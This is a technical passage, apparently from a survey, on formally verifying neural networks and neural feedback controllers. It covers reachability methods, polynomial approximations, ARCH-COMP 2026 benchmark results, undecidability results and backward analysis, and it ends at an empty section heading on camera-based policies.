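The first four benchmarks are closest to control, and their networks have at most six inputs. The winner settled every property in them. Verifiers have improved on ACAS Xu, whose properties originally took between seconds and days to check, with some checks never finishing. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds each. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties in the drone benchmark, and both settled all 80.

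Verification results are less predictable for image networks. The winner proved every property of VGGNet16, even though the network has 138 million parameters. Some of these properties let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves most neurons fixed as on or off. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties, and for 36 of the 45, the winner found a permitted change to the image that led to a wrong classification.

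Training can make a network easier to verify, but some properties remain hard. Li and colleagues describe a method that includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, it produced a controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The certified-training benchmark uses image networks trained for provable robustness. In preliminary runs limited to 1,000 seconds each, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties unsettled. The benchmark includes many of these hard properties by design, which partly explains the low success rate in the table.

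The overall figure of 94% is not an estimate for an arbitrary network. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. However, that team removed many easy properties from several of its benchmarks.

The competition's organisers also cannot confirm every proof. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimisation, received credit for 204 such claims, although its developer states that the method cannot guarantee them. The organisers recorded one wrong answer for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. These totals do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples,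 but only a false proof could make an unsafe network look safe.

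## How is a neural controller verified together with the machine it steers?

Bounds on a network's output show which commands it can send, but whether a command is dangerous depends on the machine's state when the command arrives. Steering hard left can correct a car that has drifted right, but it is dangerous if the car has already drifted left. A safety proof therefore has to cover the closed loop of network and machine.

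### One step of the loop

The two-ReLU network u = −0.8·ReLU(x) + 0.8·ReLU(−x) always outputs −0.8x. Suppose it controls the plant

x[k+1] = 1.1·x[k] + u[k] + w[k],

where w is a disturbance of at most 0.05 in either direction. The plant starts within 0.8 of its target, and states more than 1 away are unsafe. Putting −0.8x in place of u gives 0.3x + w, so the plant is at most 0.29 from its target one period later.

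An analyst who knows only the network's output range, [−0.64, 0.64], cannot make this substitution. At x = 0.8, adding the top of that range to 1.1x gives 0.88 + 0.64 + 0.05 = 1.57. This is a false alarm because the network never outputs 0.64 at that state.

Linear relaxation keeps part of the link between state and command. With a lower-bound slope of 0.5, its bounds on the command are −0.8x ± 0.32, so the next state is at most 0.24 + 0.32 + 0.05 = 0.61 from the target and the step is safe. With a lower-bound slope of 0, the bounds are −0.4x ± 0.32, and the distance bound rises to 0.93.

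Li and colleagues avoid analysing the network separately by giving α,β-CROWN the whole closed-loop map as one function, so its branch and bound works on the plant's equation and the network together. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022) also use branch and bound in *ReachLipBnB*, but take their bounds from Lipschitz constants computed in advance for selected directions. They choose the directions from simulated trajectories so that the computed set matches the shape of the real one. Using separate Lipschitz constants for the plant and the network can also lose the link between them. In the example, the plant's constant is 1.1 and the network's is 0.8, and adding them gives 1.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 1.57 again. The constant of the whole loop is 0.3, which gives the exact answer.

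### How errors grow

A loose bound is a bigger problem in a control loop than in a single network evaluation, because each period starts from the set computed for the previous one, so the overestimate carries over. The table continues the example for three periods, each starting from the interval computed for the previous one.

| Method | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output range only | 1.57 | 3.03 | 5.81 |
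| Linear relaxation, lower slope 0 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| True maximum | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Apart from the disturbance, the methods multiply their bounds on the distance by 1.9, 1.1 and 0.7 per period, while the real loop multiplies the distance by 0.3. A factor above 1 makes the bound grow without limit even though the plant is settling. The relaxation with slope 0 proves the first period safe but not the second.

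With several state variables, the computed set can also lose the relationships between them. For example, suppose a plant rotates its two-variable state by 45 degrees each period, and the possible states initially form an upright square. If the analyst encloses the rotated square in a new upright box every period, the box's width grows by a factor of √2 each time. After eight periods, the real square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it occurs even when each box is the smallest that fits.

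The remedy is to compute the present state as a function of the starting state, instead of only a range of values. Eight turns of 45 degrees then return the state exactly to where it started. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call this a functional over-approximation in *POLAR-Express* and contrast it with methods that compute only the range of the reachable set. Functional methods usually give tighter results for large starting sets, nonlinear plants and long horizons, but they have to multiply polynomials in many variables, and these grow quickly as variables are added. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 15 terms in two variables and 1,820 in twelve.

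### Enclosing the plant between commands

The plant keeps moving between commands, and it could enter and leave an unsafe state before the controller takes another measurement. Its motion usually follows a differential equation, which gives the state's rate of change and often has no closed-form solution. Verification tools divide the control period into short time steps and compute a flowpipe for each step, a set that contains every state the plant passes through during that step.

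Many tools build flowpipes from Taylor models. Suppose the plant follows dx/dt = x + u, it starts at some x₀ in [−1, 1], and the controller sends u = −2x₀ and holds it for 0.1 seconds. A tool might propose the enclosure

x(t) = x₀·(1 − t) ± 0.006.

To check it, the tool puts the enclosure into the right-hand side of the equation and integrates:

x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (x(s) − 2x₀) ds = x₀·(1 − t) − x₀·t²/2 ± 0.006·t.

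The terms after x₀·(1 − t) add up to at most 0.005 + 0.0006 = 0.0056, which fits inside the proposed 0.006. By a fixed-point theorem, an enclosure contains the true solution if this operation maps the enclosure into itself. The bound therefore holds throughout the 0.1 seconds. If the check fails, the tool tries a larger error interval, a higher degree or a shorter time step.

At the end of the step, x is within 0.006 of 0.9x₀, so its distance from the target is at most 0.906. If the tool had paired every starting state with every command in [−2, 2], the bound would have been 1.32.

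According to Wang and colleagues, most tools repeat two calculations in each control period. The tool first bounds the commands the network can give for the current set of states, then computes flowpipes, which are sets containing every state the plant can reach under those commands. The set at the end of the last flowpipe is the starting set for the next period. The system is safe up to the chosen horizon if no flowpipe contains an unsafe state. In the model used by Wang and colleagues, a command arrives in every period and takes effect at the instant of measurement.

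The loop may also contain ordinary code before and after the network. For example, a collision-avoidance controller may convert positions into relative distances for the network, then limit the network's commands to what the actuator can deliver. A proof has to include these steps because they change the network's inputs and the commands that reach the plant.

### Replacing the network with a polynomial

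Tools for flowpipes already handled polynomials when researchers began to verify neural controllers. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, therefore replaced the network with a polynomial and a bound on the difference between the two. For a network f with one input x between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d)·C(d,k)·xᵏ·(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from 0 to d and C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The polynomial averages the network's outputs at d + 1 evenly spaced points. The weights are the probabilities of getting k heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x.

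This reading of the formula gives an error bound. The share of heads, k/d, differs from x by at most 1/(2√d) on average. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, its outputs at those points differ from f(x) by at most L/(2√d) on average, so the polynomial's error at x is also at most L/(2√d). With L = 1 and degree 100, the error is at most 0.05. Reducing the bound to 0.005 would take degree 10,000.

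The bound can be very loose. In the two-ReLU example, the Bernstein polynomial reproduces −0.8x exactly, because it makes no error on straight lines. The formula, adjusted for an interval of width 1.6, still allows an error of 0.064 at degree 100. With that error allowed, the next state could be up to 0.35 from the target, while the true maximum is 0.29.

ReachNN therefore has a second error bound, based on samples. The method evaluates the difference between the network and the polynomial at many points and uses the Lipschitz constant to limit how much that difference can change between them. With 1,000 equal cells in the example, the error bound falls to about 0.0013 and the next state's bound to 0.291. A loose Lipschitz constant would loosen the error bound, so Huang and colleagues first estimate a tight one by passing the input set forward through the network.

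The method needs only a Lipschitz constant, so it accepts networks that mix activation functions. Zhu and colleagues tested its successor, ReachNN*, on the plant for which output ranges alone had given a rapidly growing set. The controller had both ReLU and hyperbolic tangent neurons, and ReachNN* proved that the plant reaches its target. ReachNN* runs the error estimate on graphics processors, which made it 7 to 422 times faster than ReachNN.

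The polynomial needs the network's output at every point of a grid, and the number of points grows as quickly with the number of inputs as it does in grid testing. At degree 100, three inputs need about a million points, so additional inputs remain a problem even on a faster processor. Wang and colleagues write that methods of this kind cannot handle more than a few dimensions, which is too broad if it includes the method of Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, whose examples had between 2 and 17 state variables. Their method fits a local polynomial to samples by regression, which doesn't require a full grid, and then computes a rigorous bound on the polynomial's distance from the network.

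### Passing sets through the layers

Later tools use the network's structure instead of treating it as a black box. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) passes a Taylor model through the network one layer at a time. Adding and scaling polynomials is exact, so the weighted sums introduce no approximation error. At each activation function, it uses a polynomial in one variable, however many inputs the network has.

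An ordinary Taylor expansion fails for ReLU, which has a corner at zero and therefore no derivative there. POLAR can use a Bernstein polynomial for the activation function instead. For ReLU on [−0.8, 0.8], the one of degree 2 is

P(z) = 0.3125·(z + 0.8)²,

which lies above ReLU by at most 0.2. In the two-ReLU network, the sums are x and −x, and

−0.8·P(x) + 0.8·P(−x) = −0.8x.

The quadratic terms cancel because the tool keeps both neurons as functions of the same x. Each neuron's error shifts the command by at most 0.16, and the two shifts are in opposite directions, so the command lies within 0.16 of −0.8x. The next state is therefore at most 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.45 from the target. Linear relaxation with slope 0.5 gave a bound of 0.61.

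The error intervals can also grow from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron has an unknown error e between −0.1 and 0.1, and two neurons in the next layer pass it on to an output that subtracts one from the other. The error cancels, but interval arithmetic gives ±0.2. POLAR keeps such errors as symbols for longer, so they can cancel before it turns them into intervals.

Verisig instead treats a sigmoid layer of the network as a continuation of the plant's motion, so a tool for differential equations can analyze both. This works because the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), satisfies the differential equation dσ/dz = σ·(1 − σ). Verisig 2.0 uses Taylor models and rewrites them in better-suited coordinates to limit the growth of their error intervals.

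Other tools work with geometric sets. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Using the same coefficient in both the state and the command preserves the link between them. In the example, let x = 0.8a and u = −0.64a + 0.32b, where a and b are coefficients. The next state is 0.24a + 0.32b plus the disturbance, which gives a bound of 0.61, as before. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the coefficients, so it can represent curved sets.

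Star sets add linear constraints on the coefficients. They suit ReLU networks because the tool can cut a set wherever a neuron switches between on and off. Two pieces are enough to represent the two-ReLU network exactly, so a tool that keeps x and u in the same set recovers the true value of 0.29. Deep networks can produce far too many pieces, so tools often enclose the ReLU instead of splitting the set.

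The table gives the plants and activation functions that seven tools accept, as Wang and colleagues describe them.

| Tool | Plant | Activation functions | Sets | Tracks the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | Linear in discrete time; continuous through CORA | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | Star sets | No |
| CORA | Nonlinear | Any continuous | Polynomial zonotopes | No |
| JuliaReach | Nonlinear | Any continuous | Zonotopes and Taylor models | No |
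| RINO | Nonlinear | Differentiable only | Intervals and interval Taylor series | No |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | Nonlinear | Any continuous | Intervals and Taylor models | No |
| Verisig 2.0 | Nonlinear | Differentiable only | Taylor models | Yes |
| POLAR-Express | Nonlinear | Any continuous | Taylor models | Yes |

RINO and Verisig 2.0 can't handle ordinary ReLU networks because they require differentiable functions. Some tools marked "No" still preserve part of the link within a step. For example, polynomial zonotopes keep dependencies between state variables, but Wang and colleagues don't count them as functional because their coefficients are not the variables of the starting state.

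POLAR-Express is a faster version of POLAR that handles ReLU more precisely and runs the computations within each layer in parallel. Its developers tested it against the other six tools on plants with up to 12 state variables and reported that it was the fastest and produced the tightest reachable sets.

### Which polynomial to use

Taylor expansions are most accurate close to one point, but a reachability tool needs a polynomial that is accurate over a whole set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show how much this can matter for smooth activation functions. The sigmoid's denominator is zero at the imaginary numbers ±πi, so even for real inputs, its Taylor series around zero converges only between −π and π. Over a wider interval, adding terms makes the approximation worse.

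A Chebyshev polynomial avoids this limit by matching the function at points spread over the whole interval, with more near the ends. The table shows the largest error of each kind of polynomial when approximating the sigmoid on [−4, 4].

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |
| 64 | 1,600,000 | 0.010 | below 0.0000000000001 |

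The Bernstein errors fall slowly, but they are much smaller than the bound from the general formula. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 0.25, so for degree 64 on an interval of width 8 the bound is 0.125, about twelve times the actual error.

Xie and Alanwar compared Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials in the same program, built on polynomial zonotopes, and changed nothing else. Their main neural benchmark, TORA, is a cart on a spring that a rotating weight must steady. They tested one controller with sigmoid neurons and another with tanh, enlarging the starting set until the calculation failed within its ten control periods. For the sigmoid controller, the calculation worked for starting sets up to 76 times the published size with Taylor polynomials and up to 102 times with Chebyshev polynomials. For the tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times.

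The errors compounded in a run with the sigmoid controller at 82 times the published size. After five commands, the widths of the Taylor and Chebyshev sets differed by at most a factor of 1.1. The Taylor set was 1.7 times as wide as the Chebyshev set after seven commands and 3.6 times as wide after nine. At the tenth, it passed the limit at which the program stops. The Chebyshev set stayed bounded, but by then it was about eight times as wide as the true set.

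These gains don't help with the published problem. At the original starting size, both versions prove the specification, and their sets agree to eight significant digits. With larger starting sets, they still perform equally well for safety limits close to the published one, because the plant's true motion already leaves no margin. The Chebyshev version does better only when the safe set is at least about twice as large. The two perform equally well on a ReLU controller, and the Chebyshev version does somewhat worse on isolated ReLU layers.

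The advantage also depends on how well the competing method is implemented. On the test systems without neural controllers, Xie and Alanwar first measured starting sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as large as with Taylor polynomials. After they tightened the Taylor version's error bounds, the ratio fell to between 1.09 and 1.22. Splitting the starting set into pieces can close the remaining gap, but on one of these systems the Taylor version then needed 1.4 to 3 times as many runs. Both versions discard some dependencies when they enclose leftover errors in a box after each step, so wrapping limits both.

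The proofs cover a discrete-time model of the plant, obtained with a standard numerical formula. They do not cover the formula's small error or the states between steps. Existing methods can bound both, but the published runs omit these bounds, so they address an easier problem than tools that enclose the solutions of the differential equation.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

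The error formula for Bernstein polynomials suggests that changing the network, rather than the verification tool, could reduce the computation needed. The error is proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant L and inversely proportional to the square root of the polynomial's degree, so halving L gives the same error bound with a quarter of the degree. With three inputs, the grid then needs about 1/64 as many points.

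Zhu and colleagues describe a 2019 method that builds on this by using knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate a trained one. The new network is trained to match the original controller's commands while keeping its own Lipschitz constant small. Verification tools then computed tighter reachable sets in less time, but Zhu and colleagues report no figures for either effect. The proof applies only to the new network, so the designer has to install that one and accept any loss of performance.

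L also has a lower limit. In the example with the factor 1.1, a plant at 0.8 needs a command of −0.13 or lower to stay within 0.8 under the worst disturbance. A network that sends zero at the target must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.13/0.8, or about 0.16. A network with a smaller constant would be easy to analyse, but its commands would be too weak to keep the plant within 0.8 under that disturbance.

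In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) use reachability before training. They work backwards from the goal of a planned path, computing for each time step a set of states from which some permitted command leads into the next set, whatever the disturbance. All the sets avoid obstacles, so a controller that always moves the plant from one set into the next is safe.

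The network learns to steer towards the centre of the next set. Its structure guarantees that every command stays within the actuator's limits, and that the command matches the planned one when the plant is exactly on the path. Although a safe command exists at every state, the trained network may not choose it. Xu and colleagues check the result with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses test runs to bound the probability of failure. This probabilistic guarantee is weaker than a reachability proof, but they note that reachability methods for neural controllers still scale poorly to many state variables and long horizons.

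### From a finite horizon to all time

A flowpipe covers only the periods that the tool computes. The proof extends to all time if the computed set is back inside the starting set at the end of some period, as with inductiveness under missed deadlines. In the two-ReLU example, relaxation with slope 0.5 shows that every state starting in [−0.8, 0.8] is within [−0.61, 0.61] after one period, so [−0.8, 0.8] is an invariant set. The same relaxation proves invariance for any starting distance from about 0.17 to 0.8, while the bound based on output ranges proves it for none.

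Some loops need more than one period to bring every state back inside the starting set. Suppose the turning plant also shrinks its state by 10% each period, and the starting set is a square that extends 1 in each direction, with corners about 1.41 from the center. After one turn of 45 degrees, the corners lie on the axes at 1.27, outside the original square. After two turns, the square extends only 0.81 in each direction and lies inside the original, so the same two steps can be repeated for all time. A tool that encloses the set in an upright box after every period instead gets a box that extends 1.62 after two periods, and it cannot complete the proof. Wrapping can prevent a proof for all time even when the computed sets are tight enough for a short horizon.

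A certificate function makes it unnecessary to follow the system over many periods. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists Lyapunov functions and barrier functions among the main kinds. A barrier function assigns a number to each state, at most zero at every starting state and above zero at every unsafe one. If a state with a value of at most zero never leads to one above zero, the plant never becomes unsafe. In the two-ReLU example, |x| − 0.8 is such a function, and the states where it is at most zero form the invariant set just found.

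A Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, can also prove that the plant approaches its target if V shrinks every period. Li and colleagues combine the plant, the controller and V, which may itself be a neural network, into one expression and use α,β-CROWN to check its sign over a box of states. In their example, the box covers two state variables between −2 and 2, and V must shrink by at least 10% per period.

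V is zero at the target both before and after the step, so it cannot strictly decrease there. The check therefore needs a small tolerance, which Li and colleagues set to one millionth. Strictly, their condition then proves only that V falls to about one hundred-thousandth and does not establish how the plant behaves below that level. A persistent disturbance has a similar but larger effect. In the two-ReLU loop, the distance is certain to shrink only while it exceeds about 0.07, so the plant approaches a small region around its target and may keep moving inside it.

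The guarantee covers only starting states where V is below some level c, chosen low enough that every state with V below c lies inside the box. From these states the plant cannot leave the box, because V would have to rise first and it decreases throughout the box. From other states in the box, the plant might still leave and reach states the verifier has not checked.

A certificate needs a check of only one period, so errors don't accumulate over time, but the check has to cover every state in the region, and someone has to find a suitable function. Flowpipes need no such function and may start from a small set, but their errors build up. A failed certificate proves little about the controller. For example, the turning plant whose state shrinks by 10% per period is stable, which can be proved using the sum of the squares of its two state variables, since that sum falls by 19% every period.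 A verifier would still correctly reject the larger of the two variables' absolute values as a certificate, because at a corner of the square it rises from 1 to 1.27 in one period.

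## How large a system can the verification tools handle?

Most public evidence of what verification tools can do with a whole control loop comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that has had a category for neural controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server. The organisers do not rank the tools. The teams choose settings for each benchmark, so the run times exclude the work of finding settings that succeed.

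### Results of the 2026 competition

The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools needed for a proof. "Disproved" means the tool found a run that breaks the requirement. The network column gives the number of hidden layers and the neurons in each, with a dash where the competition report does not list them.

| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
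|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | – | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | – | 20 | not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | – | 20 | disproved | disproved | disproved |
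| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 20 | disproved | disproved | disproved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | not proved | not proved | not proved |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 500 | not proved | not proved | not proved |

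The airplane and the quadrotor have the most state variables, 12 each. The tools disproved the airplane's requirement, which takes only one run that violates it, so the quadrotor is the largest system whose requirement they proved. Only six of the quadrotor's state variables have a range of starting values, and the other six start at exactly zero. The quadrotor's controller has fewer than 10,000 parameters. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

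The two problems that no tool solved in full are not large. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The starting set also leaves hardly any margin, since at its closest and fastest corner the spacecraft has a speed of 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. An overestimate of 2% would prevent a proof. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities. For the cart and pole, CORA succeeded after its developers shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four directions, or less than 3% of its volume.

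The fourth tool, immrax, proved the cruise control benchmark and two TORA benchmarks in 0.04 to 0.12 seconds. However, it assumes that the controller updates its command continuously instead of once per period. This can change the result, so a proof is valid only for the timing it assumes. The other three tools proved that the single pendulum enters its safe range within half a second when the command is updated every 0.05 seconds, but in a simulated run with continuous updates, the pendulum enters it too late. Even a perfect sensor and instant computation would therefore not make that controller safe.

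All 12 benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and the tools proved and disproved essentially the same ones. The main change was in speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### The cruise control benchmark in full

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a car with a neural controller follows another car that starts to brake. Each car has a position, a velocity v and an acceleration a, which makes six state variables. If c is the acceleration that the controller asks for, then

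da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001·v².

The actual acceleration follows the commanded acceleration with a lag of about half a second. The last term represents air drag. The lead car's commanded acceleration is −2 metres per second squared throughout.

The follower's network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 metres per second, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the car's own velocity, the distance to the lead car and the difference between the two cars' velocities. It computes a new command every 0.1 seconds.

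At the start, the lead car is between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The follower is between 10 and 11 metres along it at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, and neither car is accelerating. For the next 5 seconds, the follower must satisfy

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4·v,

where v is its own velocity. The required distance is about 52 metres at the start, and the real one is at least 79. A tool computes the range of both quantities over time and checks that they never overlap. All four tools proved the requirement, and none took longer than 3.2 seconds.

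This proof is weak evidence of how well the network brakes. According to the equations, a follower that ignored the lead car and kept its speed would still be 67 metres behind after 5 seconds, about 15 metres more than the rule requires. It would break the rule less than two seconds later. To break it within the 5 seconds, the network would have to command an acceleration of roughly 0.9 metres per second squared the whole time. The tools therefore only had to rule out strong acceleration, and a horizon of 10 seconds would test the controller much better.

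### What makes a proof expensive

When the computed set is too large to prove safety, most tools split the starting set into pieces and follow each one separately. CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces for the double pendulum, 640 for the standard navigation controller and 1,024 for the quadrotor, which is why verifying the quadrotor took almost an hour. JuliaReach used 240 pieces for the TORA controller with ReLU neurons.

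The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables that vary. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a box a hundredth as wide as the required set in each of six directions, and that proof took about 10 seconds. Covering the whole set would require a trillion such boxes, and checking them one after another would take some 300,000 years. CORA proved the quadrotor safe from the whole set in 33 seconds, so the precision of a tool's sets can matter more than the number of state variables.

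Discrete choices multiply in a similar way. In an aircraft benchmark not in the table, a network advises a pilot every second, and the pilot can respond to most advice with one of three accelerations. Over ten seconds, the pilot could make up to 59,049 sequences of choices. The requirement covers all of them, but the teams checked only two fixed rules, always choosing the middle acceleration and always choosing the one that brings the two aircraft closer together. For one of the four starting climb rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe under the first rule but found a violation under the second.

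A long horizon adds computation for every period and lets overestimates build up. The cart and pole needs 500 commands in 10 seconds, ten times as many as any other benchmark, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on this benchmark because of that frequency.

The way a network was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. The two navigation controllers have identical layers, but CORA took 412 seconds on the standard one and 2.3 seconds on the robust one. The robust controller was trained using whole sets of states instead of single states.

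*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of network size more directly, using controllers trained with half as many, as many and twice as many neurons as those in the competition. An ordinary forward proof took 1.7 times as long with the largest network as with the smallest for TORA, 2.2 times as long for the unicycle and only 1.03 times as long for attitude control. The choice of plant affected the time far more. TORA took 2 to 3 seconds and the unicycle 19 to 49 minutes, although both have four state variables. The unicycle's horizon has 50 steps and TORA's has 20. The unicycle's equations also multiply the speed by the sine and cosine of the steering angle, while TORA's only nonlinear term is a sine. These networks are all small, so the result may not extend to much larger ones.

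### Why no tool can settle every case

No tool can decide for every neural controller whether the plant ever reaches an unsafe state. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by showing that a control loop can simulate a two-counter machine, which is a simple computer. Better algorithms and faster processors will still extend what the tools can prove.

A two-counter machine has two counters that hold whole numbers and a program with numbered lines. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 unless the counter is zero, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The last line stops the machine. Such machines can in principle carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops.

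A ReLU network can carry out one step of the program. Its three inputs are the current line p and the two counters, c and d. For whole numbers p, the expression

a = ReLU(p − 2) − 2·ReLU(p − 3) + ReLU(p − 4)

equals 1 if p is 3 and 0 otherwise, so it detects whether the machine is on line 3. If that line adds 1 to the first counter, the network outputs c + a as the new counter and p + a as the new line. If the line subtracts 1, the new counter is ReLU(c − a).

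Now suppose the machine jumps from line 3 to line 7 when c is zero. ReLU(a − c) equals 1 only when the machine is on line 3 and c is zero, so the new line is p + a + 3·ReLU(a − c). On line 3, this gives 7 if c is zero and 4 otherwise. The full network has a group of neurons like this for every line, and only the group for the current line changes anything.

The plant's next state is the network's output, so the loop reaches a state with the last line's number exactly when the program stops. No tool can always decide whether the loop reaches such a state, because it could then also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

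The undecidability result holds even for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and even when the system starts from a single known state. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs is not fixed. Schilling and Zimmermann chose a trivial plant because the problem was already known to be undecidable for sufficiently complex plants, even without a controller.

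Their counters can grow without limit, which no physical quantity can. But they cite an earlier proof by Siegelmann and Sontag of undecidability for networks whose neurons output only values between 0 and 1. Those networks store unlimited information in the digits of a number, so the argument still depends on infinite precision, which no real sensor has.

For plants that switch between a finite number of linear equations, Schilling and Zimmermann give a procedure that checks whether the plant can reach an unsafe state after one period, then after two, and so on. Each check finishes, so the procedure can decide whether the plant is safe over any fixed number of periods, and it will eventually find any failure that exists. If the plant is safe, the procedure runs forever. Proving safety for all time requires something more, such as an inductive set or a barrier function, and the theorem means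 that no method can find such a proof for every safe plant.

### Working backwards from the goal

Forward analysis is least precise at the end of the horizon because its overestimates build up over time. FABRIC therefore analyzes the first part of the horizon forwards from the starting set and the last part backwards from the goal or the unsafe set. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), by the same team, outlined the idea a little earlier, without measurements.

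The two-ReLU loop, in which the next state is 0.3x plus a disturbance of at most 0.05, shows how forward and backward analysis can be combined. Suppose the goal is to bring the plant within 0.1 of its target. The plant is guaranteed to get there in one period if 0.3·|x| + 0.05 is at most 0.1, so it must start within 0.167 of the target. For a guarantee in two periods, it must start within 0.389. One forward step takes every start within 0.8 to a state within 0.29, which is inside the two-period set, so a plant that starts within 0.8 reaches the goal after three periods.

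Because of the disturbance, it matters whether an approximate backward set is too large or too small. From x = 0.5, the plant might reach the goal in one period, but only under some disturbances. A proof that the plant reaches its goal may use only states that succeed under every disturbance, so the backward set must not include any others. To prove that the plant avoids danger, the backward set must include every state that could reach the unsafe set under some disturbance, and it may include extra states.

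For the unsafe set, FABRIC encodes the network and bounds on the plant's equations as a mixed-integer program, which gives the lowest and highest possible value of each state variable one or more steps earlier. These values form a box. FABRIC then repeats the calculation inside the box, where the bounds on the equations are tighter. For the goal set, it samples points, keeps those that lead into the goal, fits a box among them and checks the whole box with a forward proof.

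Adding backward analysis made verification faster for the unicycle but slower for TORA and attitude control. For the unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues needed 9 to 13 minutes to prove that the plant reaches its goal and avoids danger, compared with 19 to 49 minutes for forward analysis alone. FABRIC took 17 to 26 seconds for TORA instead of 2 to 3, and three to four hours for attitude control instead of about two. The unicycle's gain is surprisingly large, since backward analysis covered only the last 3 of 50 steps. Forward analysis alone must have spent most of its time on those 3 steps, or divided the 50 steps less favourably.

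The comparison is also with a slow kind of forward analysis, which encodes the plant and the network together as an optimisation problem. In the competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved their versions of the unicycle and attitude benchmarks in 3 to 11 seconds. The tests differ, because Akinwande and colleagues trained new controllers and used models that advance in discrete steps. Even so, the gap in running time is so wide that FABRIC looks more like an improvement to a precise but slow method than a way to verify larger systems.

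### Simpler sets and graphics processors

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool designed to handle larger systems by limiting the polynomials in its Taylor models. DiffReach keeps only a constant, the linear terms and the products of time with each variable, and moves everything else into the error interval. With 72 state variables, this takes about 10,500 coefficients, while keeping every quadratic term would add about 194,000. The sets also have a fixed size in memory, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. However, a strongly curved set needs a wide error interval.

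The tool can also calculate how a small change in the network would change the reachable set. During training, it can therefore penalise controllers with large reachable sets, instead of leaving verification to the end. A robot can use the same information to choose between planned actions. Shen and Chou tested this on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, including on real hardware.

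Their tests include systems with up to 72 dimensions, six times the competition's maximum, but dimension alone is a poor measure of difficulty. When DiffReach evaluates a plan, it follows a fixed sequence of actions over a limited horizon, and the robot then plans again from its new state. This is easier than proving that a feedback controller is safe from a large set of starting states over a long period. The plant model may also be a trained network, and the guarantee then covers the model's predictions, not the robot itself.

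### Camera-based policies and random testing

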